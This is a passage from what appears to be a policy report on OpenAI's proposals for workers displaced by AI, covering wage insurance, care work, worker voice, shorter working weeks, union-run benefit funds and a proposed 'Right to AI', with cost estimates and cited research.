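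For the claims processor, pay is a bigger problem than the number of jobs. She could start work as an aide within weeks, but the median aide earned $34,900 in 2024, about $15,000 less than her old salary. TAA-style wage insurance would raise her first-year income to $42,450, but she would reach the $10,000 cap four months into the second year. Better-paid care jobs require long courses that many older workers cannot afford. Registered nurses earned a median of $93,600, but a nursing qualification takes two to four years, and counsellors usually need a master's degree.

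Governments could raise care aides' pay because they provide much of the money for it. Raising pay for 4.3 million aides from $34,900 to $50,000 would cost about $65 billion a year before payroll taxes if all of them worked full-time, and less in practice because many work part-time. But the 2025 budget law reduces federal spending on Medicaid, the country's largest payer for long-term care, by more than $900 billion over ten years. A bill that promises to help workers move into care jobs without funding more care would mainly add applicants for existing jobs, which could push wages down.

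Direct public employment would avoid part of this problem. Edwards (2026) suggests letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps (the federal community service programme) and work such as the census. A public job gives a worker a wage and recent experience, although temporary projects may not teach skills that other employers want. Very short placements are also poorly suited to care work, because children and frail people do badly when their carers keep changing.

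### Paying family caregivers

OpenAI's "family benefit" would pay people for care they already provide at home. OpenAI wants recipients to be able to combine it with part-time work, study or starting a business. The cost depends largely on who counts as a caregiver. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, estimated that 38 million people gave adults 36 billion hours of unpaid care in 2021, worth $600 billion. Paying each of them $500 a month would cost $228 billion a year, excluding parents of young children. Paying $1,000 a month to the five million people who provide the most intensive care would cost $60 billion a year.

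Most states already let some Medicaid recipients pay relatives for their care. In randomised trials that began in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey in the late 1990s, recipients who controlled their own care budgets and often hired family members had fewer unmet needs and were more satisfied than those who relied on agencies. The trials support paying relatives for needed care, but they were not designed to test whether the payments could replace a lost salary.

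Benefit rules can undermine OpenAI's aim of combining care with part-time work, as Britain's Carer's Allowance shows. In the year to April 2026, it paid £83.30 a week to people who provided at least 35 hours of care a week, but a carer who earned more than £196 a week after certain deductions lost all of it. Thousands of carers who went slightly over the limit later had to repay large sums. A benefit that shrank gradually as earnings rose would avoid this but cost more. It would also need to include pension credits, or people who leave work to care for a parent would be poorer in old age.

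### Matching the help to the loss

| Situation | Main support | What to add | Who still loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short spell out of work | Unemployment insurance | Help from staff with the job search; health cover | People who do not qualify or never apply |
| A permanent pay cut | Wage insurance | A short course for jobs that employers are trying to fill | New entrants; workers whose pay falls furthest |
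| No comparable work | Longer income support, becoming an income guarantee if job losses persist | Public or care jobs at decent pay; longer training for those with time to benefit | Workers just outside the eligibility rules |

For a short spell of unemployment, the most valuable addition may be health insurance, which Edwards considers the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme. The average employer plan for a family cost about $27,000 in 2025. Keeping that coverage for six months through COBRA would cost the claims processor nearly $13,800, more than the $11,700 she would receive in unemployment benefits over the same period. Help with the job search is much cheaper. During the last long slump, Nevada required claimants to attend a meeting that combined an eligibility check with job-search advice. The meetings shortened claims by about three weeks on average and saved several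 times what they cost.

Wage insurance works best for workers who face a permanent pay cut, provided the cap is high enough to matter. If comparable work has disappeared, wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find any job, and retraining helps only if other occupations are hiring. Marinescu's plan covers both possibilities with two tiers. The first extends unemployment benefits and adds retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The second provides an income guarantee if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting.

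On the day the claims processor loses her job, neither she nor the state knows which of these situations she is in. The state could start paying her unemployment benefits, help her look for work, and tell her immediately that wage insurance will cover part of any pay cut. That promise costs nothing until she accepts a job, when the state can judge from her new wage how much help she needs. An adviser could review her prospects after about three months, before her benefits run out, and offer her a course or a public job if employers in her field have stopped hiring.

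## Giving workers a say and a share of the productivity gains

OpenAI's two workplace ideas, worker voice and efficiency dividends, would apply while the claims processor still has her job. Both would be voluntary for her employer unless legislators added duties that OpenAI does not propose.

### What OpenAI asks of employers, unions and governments

OpenAI wants workers to have "a formal way to collaborate with management" on AI, according to the extracts in Minutes' *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*. Dunaway quotes a more useful passage in *OpenAI's 2026 industrial policy paper has direct implications for HR*. It calls for limiting AI that would "intensify workloads, narrow autonomy, or undermine fair scheduling and pay". If the claims processor's daily quota rose from 40 files to 60 when the AI system arrived, she could argue that her workload had intensified. OpenAI does not say who would hear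 her complaint or what they could make the employer do.

The dividend would come as routine work and operating costs fall. CFO Dive reports that governments would give companies incentives to put more into retirement plans, pay a larger share of health costs, and subsidise care for children and older relatives. OpenAI also suggests "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity gains, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Unions' only role would be to run pilots of a 32-hour week with employers.

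A worker could not enforce any of this. To give workers a legal right to a say, a legislature would have to decide which employers it covers, whether the duty begins before the company buys an AI system or only before staff use it, what information the company must hand over, and which agency can impose a penalty. Dividends would also require a definition of the productivity gain. An insurer could easily credit its savings to a better claims manual, so a rule about hours or contribution rates would be much easier to check than one about "AI productivity".

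### Five ways to give workers a voice

| Form of voice | What the employer must do | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Ask for workers' views | The employer decides |
| Advance notice | Warn workers a set time ahead | The employer decides |
| Joint committee | Discuss its plans regularly with worker representatives | Usually the employer decides |
| Works council, as in Germany | Get the council's consent on certain matters | An arbitration panel decides |
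| Bargaining rights | Negotiate in good faith with a union | Workers can strike |

Australian employers already have to consult staff about major workplace changes, as Employment Hero points out. The duty usually begins only after the employer has made a definite decision, but it can still matter. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, and the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The workers could challenge the bank because they knew that calls were rising and had a union and a tribunal to turn to.

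Without that backing, an employer can consult almost anyone it likes. Callinan's *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?* describes how Ireland's health service prepared its AI strategy with a working group of more than 30 organisations, none of which represented workers, even though the public-service pay agreement had committed the employer to consult on digital change.

Advance notice gives workers time to prepare for a decision they can't stop. The federal WARN law requires notice of large layoffs but not of new technology. Some unions have negotiated more. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* cites the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas, whose 2023 casino contracts provide up to six months' notice of technology that threatens jobs, and severance of $2,000 for each year worked. A casino worker with ten years' service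 would get $20,000, twice the maximum paid under the federal wage insurance scheme. Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson found in 1988 that workers who received notice were more likely to move straight to another job, but that notice made little difference to how long the others were unemployed.

Joint committees can improve the technology, because staff know which steps in a process fail. The American health company Kaiser Permanente has had a formal partnership with many of its unions since 1997. Adam Seth Litwin found in 2011 that its introduction of electronic health records brought larger improvements in clinics where employees were more involved. Employers therefore have a self-interested reason to listen to staff, although a committee that makes the system work better may also help the employer replace people sooner.

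A company without a union could break the law by setting up such a committee. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA) bars employers from dominating or funding a labour organisation, to stop them creating unions they control. In 1992 the federal labour board applied the ban to Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer that had set up staff committees on pay and attendance. An insurer that followed OpenAI's advice by creating a staff committee to negotiate over AI, workloads and pay could face the same ruling. It could safely run a suggestion scheme, but that would not really be the formal way to collaborate that OpenAI proposes. A company would therefore need either a union or a change in the law to carry out OpenAI's idea, and labour advocates have long opposed loosening the ban.

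German workers can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees. The employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor staff, which covers many AI systems, and since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. The council can't veto layoffs, but it can insist on compensation. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses Deutsche Telekom as a case study and argues that such constraints encourage employers to invest in skills. Deutsche Telekom is partly state-owned and has a strong union, so it is a favourable case. Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the wider research on German-style worker representation in 2022 and found small or no effects on pay and productivity, so works councils probably don't harm companies much or raise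 workers' pay much.

Bargaining rights are stronger because workers can withhold their labour. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and makes studios tell writers when material they are given was AI-generated. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and conditions. But in 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company did not have to bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, only over the effects. An employer can argue that replacing a department with AI is a similar decision. Congress could settle the question by making AI deployment a mandatory subject of bargaining.

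But only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* warns that even high membership is sometimes not enough. Sectoral bargaining sets terms for a whole industry, so an insurer that agreed to share its savings would not have to compete with insurers that kept theirs. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, recommends that Congress let states provide for bargaining over AI with several employers at once, which states cannot do now because the NLRA overrides their laws.

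### What unions want, and what they said about the paper

Kevin Callinan, responding on behalf of Fórsa, an Irish public-service union, considers many of the proposals worth serious engagement and agrees that AI's gains require a new way of sharing prosperity. But he objects that OpenAI wants governments to manage disruption caused by its own products while it lobbies against rules that might slow those products down. He also notes that the word "union" appears once in 13 pages. Minutes makes the same count and adds that OpenAI never mentions collective bargaining, despite holding up the New Deal as a model. This is a serious omission, because Congress gave private-sector workers a legal right to bargain in 1935 as part of the New Deal.

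The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, has published eight principles on AI that go further than OpenAI's proposals. OpenAI offers workers input, while the federation wants employers to negotiate the adoption of new technology. It also wants human review of automated decisions about hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal, a right to appeal them, and financial penalties for employers and AI companies that harm workers. Public agencies would have to negotiate with staff before adopting tools that affect their work, and unions would help shape taxpayer-funded AI research. OpenAI and the federation agree mostly on aims, such as safer and better jobs.

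The Economic Policy Institute's 2026 programme starts with the balance of power between workers and employers. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, its 30 November brief with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, cites contracts that already limit surveillance and protect against displacement. It recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would fine employers who retaliate against union supporters and provide for arbitration when a new union and an employer cannot agree on a first contract. The House passed the bill in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate. Even in the new Democratic Congress, the bill will probably need 60 votes in the Senate and could face a veto.

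Workers without a union would get more immediate help from some of the think tank's older proposals. *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* asks Congress to make employers disclose their use of monitoring and automated decisions, and to ban AI from dismissing workers without human involvement. The think tank and its partners appealed to Congress again in April 2026 with a letter from 40 organisations, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later signed it.

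Unions have different interests in AI. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that building unions are already benefiting from data-centre construction, while others are concentrating on protections. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, is sceptical of having AI companies give the government shares so that it can distribute the returns, according to Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*. She says unions will use bargaining and strikes where Congress does not act (National Press Club, *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*).

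The federation's polling suggests that voters would support both of OpenAI's workplace ideas. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce AI and 78% thought workers should share in the profits. Few people oppose either idea in principle, so a question that mentioned higher prices or fewer new jobs would test support better.

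### What a 32-hour week requires

Cutting the work week from 40 hours to 32 removes 20% of working time. To keep total output the same, workers have to produce 25% more per hour (40 ÷ 32 = 1.25). If weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay also rises by 25%. In an example from *FAQ for Workers*, a $15 hourly wage becomes $18.75.

| Gain in output per hour | Week that keeps output unchanged | Output if the week is cut to 32 hours |
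|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38.1 hours | 84% of the old level |
| 10% | 36.4 hours | 88% |
| 14.3% | 35 hours | 91% |
| 25% | 32 hours | 100% |

At a normal productivity growth rate of 2% a year, a 25% gain takes a little over 11 years, and workers would have to forgo real pay rises throughout. AI might produce that gain much faster in claims processing, but a ward nurse or a receptionist has to be present for the whole shift. Holding "service levels constant" in those jobs means hiring more people. A hospital that moved 100 nurses to 32 hours would need another 25 to cover the same shifts, and its nursing wage bill would rise by a quarter.

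Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, contrasts the voluntary pilots with the 35-hour week in the German car industry, which rests on binding agreements between unions and employers. German metalworkers went on strike for it in 1984 and reached 35 hours in 1995. The reduction from 40 hours needed 14.3% more output per hour, or about 1.3% a year over the decade, which companies could plan for. ETUC (2025), the European federation of unions, has studied newer agreements that shorten hours without cutting pay. A legislature could also shorten the working week gradually, by one or two hours a year as productivity rises, instead of asking employers to raise output per hour by 25% at once.

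American unions also support shortening the workweek by law. Allwork.Space's *Work-Life Balance Revolution* (2024) reports that the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO back Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a 32-hour week. CMM's *Proposed US Act Would Shorten Workweek* lists the AFL-CIO as a supporter of a House bill too. Sanders's bill would phase in overtime pay after 32 hours and forbid employers to cut wages to compensate. Unlike a pilot, these rules would apply whether or not productivity had risen.

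### What the four-day-week trials show

In the best-known trial, held in Britain in 2022, employers cut hours for six months without cutting pay. A large majority planned to keep the new schedule, according to Alabama Public Radio (2023). Workers reported better health, and revenue held up at the companies that supplied figures. Two earlier pilots, covering 33 companies and 903 employees, mostly in the United States and Ireland, had similarly positive results, according to SHRM.

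Most of the British participants did not reach 32 hours. Average working time fell from about 38 hours to 34, which required about 12% more output per hour to maintain output, less than half the gain that OpenAI's version would require. Companies achieved much of this gain by shortening meetings and reducing interruptions. They can do that only once, and a well-run claims department may have little such waste to remove.

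The companies also volunteered. A manager who expects a four-day week to fail does not sign up for one, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen at an average employer. CMM reported that the British trial involved 70 companies, but the published results cover 61. If the other nine dropped out because the schedule did not work, the results are too favourable. Self-selection also limits a 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* study of four-day-week trials, because its firms chose to take part.

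A government that paid for pilots could get better evidence cheaply. It could invite applications, randomly choose which companies start now and which start a year later, and compare the two groups. It could also require the companies to record more concrete measures than revenue, such as the number of claims settled and the share that customers appeal.

### Why an employer would share the gain

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims processors who each earn $50,000 a year, and AI lets each of them process 25% more claims an hour. The insurer can keep all 100 on a 32-hour week at the same pay, but it saves nothing on wages and still has to pay for the AI. Or it can lay off 20 people, keep the other 80 on 40 hours and save $1 million a year in wages. If it could sell more insurance, it might keep everyone on full hours, but the extra revenue would go to the company unless it raised pay.

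This calculation gives the insurer no reason to choose the shorter week. Minutes makes the strongest version of the objection, that American companies have never voluntarily shared productivity gains. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, gives figures that fit this claim: since 1973, productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week. Weekly wages leave out benefits and fall when people work fewer hours, so the wage figure overstates the problem. But the Economic Policy Institute, which measures hourly pay including benefits, finds that productivity has grown more than twice as fast as typical pay since 1979.

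Employers share gains when they need workers badly enough. In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' daily pay to $5 and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. No union or law made him do it; so many people were leaving that he had to hire several for every job. When American employers were short of staff in 2021 and 2022, pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, few of whom have a union. A tight labour market is therefore an alternative to bargaining power, but one that mass displacement would destroy. An insurer does not need to offer a four-day week to keep claims processors when thousands of them are looking for work.

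Workers with bargaining power can win a share of the gains even when machines are replacing people. West Coast dockworkers could close the ports, so in 1960 the shipping employers agreed to pay $29 million over five and a half years in return for their consent to mechanisation. The money funded early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and the employers saved several times as much. But the deal protected the dockworkers already on the register and gave nothing to the young men the docks no longer needed to hire. A union contract on AI could leave out new entrants in the same way.

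OpenAI would reply that incentives can change the employer's calculation. The tax break for employers' health insurance did, though it now costs the Treasury hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Incentives have also shortened working hours. From 1996, France cut payroll contributions for companies that reduced hours by at least 10% and hired more staff or avoided layoffs. Roughly 3,000 agreements followed, covering about 2% of employees, before a new government made a 35-hour week the legal standard.

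An incentive would have to replace most of the $1 million a year the insurer gives up, or up to $10,000 for each of the 100 workers, though lower staff turnover might reduce that somewhat. Unemployment benefits for the 20 people it would otherwise lay off would be a one-time cost of at most $234,000. Governments could still prefer to pay for the shorter week because it keeps people in work and paying taxes, but this could cost up to $10 billion a year for a million workers. Tax credits for firms that retain and retrain staff would also have to be weighed against the cost of unemployment benefits.

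Incentives for better benefits are cheaper and easier to abuse. The insurer could lay off the 20 processors, add 3% of pay to the retirement accounts of the remaining 80, and still claim the incentive. The contributions would cost $120,000, leaving it with $880,000 of the savings from the layoffs. OpenAI's wording doesn't rule this out. Legislators could deny the incentive to any company that had cut jobs in the same department within the past year. They could also require a flat contribution, because a matching contribution gives nothing to workers who can't afford to save.

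### Solidarity Insurance

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, wants to use the safety net to rebuild the bargaining power that dividends depend on. Under his plan, a worker who lost her job could choose between the state's unemployment fund and a "worker choice" fund run by a union or another certified labour organisation. The worker choice fund would pay her benefits, help her find work and arrange training. Employers and workers would finance the funds through payroll contributions, supplemented by federal subsidies, and the state would transfer enough to the worker choice funds to cover benefits for everyone who chose them.

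The claims processor has probably never dealt with a union. If one paid her benefits and found her a job, she might join it, and she would know whom to call if her next employer brought in AI. Hertel-Fernandez also expects union funds to steer people towards better-paid jobs with union contracts.

Sweden, Denmark and Finland have run unemployment insurance through union-linked funds for generations, an arrangement known as the Ghent system after the Belgian city where it began. Their union membership rates are among the highest in the world, but the link between the insurance and membership is fragile. When Sweden raised the cost of belonging to the funds in 2007, union membership fell from 77% of employees to 71% in two years. In Finland, many workers moved to an independent fund that offered the insurance without the union. An American version that let people take the benefits without ever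 joining a union could likewise do little to sustain membership.

Members also do not automatically gain bargaining rights. American unions win those rights one workplace at a time, usually by a majority vote, and an unemployed claims processor has no workplace to vote in. Solidarity Insurance would give unions contacts and money for services, but they would still need something like the PRO Act or sectoral bargaining to win contracts for their new members.

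Running the funds would be difficult too. A union would have to refuse claims from people it hoped to recruit, and build checks against the kind of identity fraud that overwhelmed the states in 2020. If its fund mainly attracted workers in stable industries, the state fund would be left with workers who cost more to cover, so the transfers would have to reflect each group's risk of unemployment. Federal law also generally requires state civil servants to decide who is eligible for benefits, so Congress would have to change the law before a state could hand over the whole job.

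Polling by Blue Rose Research and the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, found that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides. A state could start smaller by paying unions to provide job-search help and training while its own staff continued to decide claims. The state would then learn whether displaced workers want a union's help before it trusted unions with the benefits.

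## Making AI available to everyone

A claims processor who loses her job at an insurer would also lose the company's AI account, which she may have used every day. OpenAI's proposed Right to AI would give her affordable access of her own and training in how to use it. A related proposal, "AI-first entrepreneurs", would help her use AI to start a business. Both are based on the assumption that lack of access is a large part of what holds people back, and there is now enough evidence to test that.

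### From free tools to essential infrastructure

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, proposed the right in Semafor in August 2025. He compared AI to electricity and clean water, and argued that nobody should be excluded from modern life because they cannot afford it. His framework had six parts: compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. He promised useful free tools but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems", and noted that most OpenAI users were already on free tiers.

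OpenAI already supplied much of the minimum access to AI that it proposed, and most of the new duties would fall on others. Schools would teach AI skills, governments would open their data and buy from a wider range of AI companies, and large technology platforms would have to stop favouring their own AI products. The duty on platforms would help OpenAI directly, because it competes with Google, Apple and Microsoft but owns no major operating system.

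In April 2026 OpenAI compared expanding access to AI with mass literacy efforts and with bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. Those three efforts worked differently. Governments taught reading in free schools and made children attend. American farms got electricity after 1935 largely from cooperatives that built lines with cheap federal loans, because private utilities found rural customers unprofitable. Private companies supply most internet access, with subsidies for poor households and remote areas. Minutes objects that the New Deal built power lines rather than handing out credits to spend at a private utility.

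By September, OpenAI had gone further, calling in *The Participation Economy* (2026) for access to advanced AI to be treated as economic infrastructure. The paper, written for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, also proposes using schools, libraries and job centres to put agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) within everyone's reach. Two of the outside projects OpenAI funds should make the idea more precise. The European Centre for International Political Economy will draft a practical framework for a Right to AI, and a Brazilian mathematics institute will evaluate the idea in scientific research. Both will report in 2027.

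### What kind of right it is

A legal right requires someone to have a duty. Since 2010, designated telecoms companies in Finland have had to offer homes and businesses a connection of at least one megabit per second at a reasonable price, and the government later raised that minimum speed. If a company refuses, the household can complain to a regulator. OpenAI summarises its own proposal as "ensuring affordable, widespread availability and training", which leaves out who must provide the service, how good it must be and what people can do if they don't get it.

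Without those terms, the right could mean a subsidy, which Congress can end, or a public service like a library. It could also mean a goal for the market, which OpenAI could say had been met once its free product was good enough. OpenAI's proposals mostly fit the market goal, with public money for people the market doesn't reach.

OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* describes a plan to make intelligence available to everyone, as electricity is. American electric utilities usually have to serve every customer in their area at regulator-approved prices. Legislators who take the comparison seriously could ask AI companies to do the same.

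Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 has a similar name, but it limits the government's power to restrict how people use computing resources and doesn't require anyone to supply them.

### How good a model, and how much of it

OpenAI's free tier is a natural starting point for a minimum standard. In August 2026 the company removed its limit on how many text messages free users can send, but kept limits on images, voice and other features (Bonifacic, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, 2026).

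Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, while subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than an older model and Sol made 68% fewer, according to the Ukrainian report *ChatGPT пропонує необмежені текстові чати для безкоштовних користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). In October, OpenAI extended GPT-6 to free users, about a month after subscribers got it, according to Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026).

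For ordinary questions, the free service is not far behind the paid one. The larger gap is in how much work people can get done. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that a typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as a typical user. It also estimates that, in a sample of people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the share who asked for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from almost none in December 2025 to over 25% in May 2026. These estimates don't measure how much of the requested work Codex finished.

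A law that guaranteed unlimited text chat would have seemed generous in 2025 but would already leave out the most valuable use of AI. Similarly, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, defined adequate broadband as a download speed of 25 megabits per second from 2015 until 2024, while households came to need far more. An AI standard could become outdated within a year, so a legislature might instead define the minimum by tasks, such as preparing a small firm's accounts, and have an agency review the list every six months.

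Any guarantee of access also depends on capacity. Ubergizmo reported in September that OpenAI had paused new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive individual plan, because GPT-6 Astra was straining its servers. If the company cannot always serve customers willing to pay the most, a public contract needs to specify what happens to subsidised users in a shortage.

Advertising helps pay for the free tier. If legislators count that tier as fulfilling the right, they should decide whether a company may use a displaced worker's questions about debt or illness to target advertisements at her.

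### Who qualifies, and what else they need

Eligibility could extend to every adult, people on low incomes, displaced workers or institutions. The paper mentions "schools, libraries, and underserved communities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*). Library access is cheap and needs no means test, but a jobseeker with an hour at a shared computer can't leave an AI agent working overnight.

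A subscription is also of little use without an internet connection and a suitable device. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 57% of adults in households earning under $30,000 had broadband at home, compared with 95% of those in households earning $100,000 or more. Most of those without it have smartphones, which are fine for asking questions but awkward for checking a spreadsheet an agent has built. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports wider broadband and device access for schools, libraries and community institutions, though not for individual workers at home.

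### Five ways to supply it

| Method | Example and terms | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free commercial tier | ChatGPT: unlimited text, limits on images and voice | No public cost | The company can change the terms |
| Voucher | Singapore: six months of premium AI tools for people who take selected courses | The worker can choose a supplier | Can keep prices up |
| Bulk contract | California State University: $16.9 million for 18 months, for more than 500,000 students and staff | Very low price per person | Ties users to one supplier |
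| Public computing | India: AI chips for researchers and start-ups at under $1 an hour | Supports new products and research | Little use without technical skills |
| Open-weight model | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b: free to download, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory | Nobody can withdraw it | Weaker than the best models; users need their own hardware |

California State University's 2025 contract with OpenAI cost about $2 per person per month, a tenth of the usual price of ChatGPT Plus. Large buyers can get such discounts because many of the people covered hardly use the service, and because students may later become paying customers. In September 2025, under a smaller national agreement, Estonia began giving about 20,000 secondary-school pupils access to AI tools, with training for their teachers.

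*The Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed a much larger scheme: giving everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That would have been about £29 per person, when an individual subscription cost £20 a month. Kyle reportedly never took the idea very seriously. It would also have left the government dependent on a single American company when the contract came up for renewal.

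Salvaggio compares the Right to AI to CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It was proposed in a 2024 California bill, which OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed. A 2025 law revived the plan but only set up a group to design the cluster, with a report due by January 2027. Even if California builds it, the claims processor would benefit only indirectly, through products that others make with it.

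Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A state could host one for its residents, which would protect them from a sudden price rise and avoid sending their data to a company. But the state would have to pay for computing and security, and replace the model as better ones appeared. A mixed system is probably more practical, with the free tier for most people, a public contract for those who need more, and an open-weight model as a fallback in negotiations.

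### What a subsidy would cost

The closest American precedent is the Affordable Connectivity Program, which took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, or up to $75 on tribal lands. About 23 million households had joined by early 2024. A $30 monthly discount for that many households costs roughly $8.3 billion a year.

| Who receives help | Monthly amount | Cost per year |
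|---|---|---|
| 23 million households, for broadband | $30 | $8.3 billion |
| 100 million adults, at the usual ChatGPT Plus price | $20 | $24 billion |
| 100 million adults, at California State's bulk price | About $2 | $2.4 billion |
| 1 million displaced workers, for six months each | $20 | $120 million |

Congress gave the broadband programme $14.2 billion in 2021 but no permanent funding. The FCC stopped accepting new households in February 2024, and the programme closed that June. Bills to extend it had support from both parties but never reached a floor vote in either chamber. The same $14.2 billion would fund the AI subsidy, at $24 billion a year, for about seven months. People who had built a business or a job search around the AI service would then have to pay for it themselves or lose it. E-Rate, which subsidises internet access for schools and libraries, has lasted since the 1990s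 because a levy on telecoms companies funds it.

Critics of the programme, including Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, also argued that most of its money went to people who already had broadband. The FCC responded with a survey in which 68% of households reported previously having inconsistent service or none at all. Both claims can be true, because a household that kept losing its connection when money ran short could be counted both as already having broadband and as having had inconsistent service.

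This criticism would apply even more strongly to an AI subsidy, because a good free product already exists. If 80 million of the 100 million recipients would have been happy with the free tier or paid for a subscription anyway, the government would spend $24 billion to help the other 20 million. That is $1,200 a year for each of them, five times the price of the subscription.

### Who uses AI now

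Most Americans seem to have access already. In Michigan, Nevada and South Carolina, 73% of voters polled had used AI in the past year, according to EconoTimes' *Open Frontier Proposes Federal AI Plan to Expand Work Access*. Open Frontier, which published the figure, did not name the pollster or give the sample size. Only 29% of the same voters expected AI to add jobs where they live.

Use at work is lower and less equal. Gallup reported in January 2026 that 49% of American employees never used AI in their jobs and only 12% used it daily. About two-thirds of people whose jobs could be done from home used it at least occasionally, compared with about one-third of those whose jobs could not. Nurses and warehouse staff can use the same free chatbot as analysts, but they have fewer occasions to use it at work.

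OpenAI presents its users as broadly representative. Its June agenda reports that the company has as many female users as male ones, and more users who earn under $100,000 than over it. The income figure is weak evidence of representativeness, because roughly four in five American workers earn less than $100,000. If 55% of ChatGPT's American users earned less than that, high earners would still be heavily over-represented.

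Among OpenAI's paying business customers, the 10% that used its products most generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user in June 2026 as companies in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Although OpenAI calls access to AI a right, it attributes this gap more to differences in training, tools and the redesign of work than to access. It also warns of a "conversion gap" between people who can turn AI into income and people who cannot.

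Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT. Users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT was free, and the obstacles workers reported were mostly employers' restrictions and a need for training. In a later survey by the two economists, adoption was 83% where employers encouraged it and 47% where they didn't.

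### Does access narrow the gap between workers?

In many of the early experiments, weaker workers gained most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to a random half of about 450 professionals doing short writing tasks in 2023. The group with ChatGPT finished 40% faster, graders scored its work 18% higher, and the gap between good and poor writers shrank. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices improved far more, while the most experienced agents gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly.

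Those tasks were narrow, and the customer-support tool had learned from the company's best agents. Results are less equal when people have to decide for themselves what to do. In a trial with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random group an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It had no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well increased their revenue and profits by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The adviser gave both groups many sensible suggestions, so the difference seems to have come from which ones the owners chose.

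Access to AI can therefore narrow gaps among people doing the same well-defined job and widen them among people running their own affairs. A displaced worker looking for work or starting a firm is in the second group, so she needs advice from a person as well as access to the tools. A subsidy could come with a course, as in Singapore. Open Frontier would combine affordable AI tools with paid entry-level jobs and income support, and test the package for 12 months in three states and one metropolitan area. It has not announced any funding. A pilot that gave some participants only the tools and others the whole package would largely show whether the tools are enough on their own.

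### Helping displaced workers start firms

OpenAI's "startup-in-a-box" would contain template contracts, shared back-office services, and a micro-grant or revenue-based financing, an advance that the business repays with a percentage of its sales. Unions and other worker organisations could arrange training and help negotiate contracts, according to The Decoder.

The claims processor knows why insurers reject claims, so she might set up a service that helps patients appeal. AI could draft the letters and keep the accounts, and a standard contract would save her a lawyer's fee. If she took a $10,000 advance and agreed to repay $13,000 from 10% of her sales, she would finish repaying it in just under three years with monthly sales of $4,000. Her payments would shrink when her sales fell, unlike those on a bank loan. But after the $4,800 annual repayment, health insurance and self-employment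 tax, $48,000 a year in sales would leave her with much less than her old $50,000 salary.

Her customers and former colleagues would have the same AI. A patient can ask a free chatbot to write the appeal, and dozens of other dismissed processors could open the same business in the same month. Cheaper tools make it easier to start a firm but harder to charge much for its work. She would have to sell something the model cannot supply, such as her judgment about which appeals will succeed or her willingness to spend an afternoon on the phone with the insurer.

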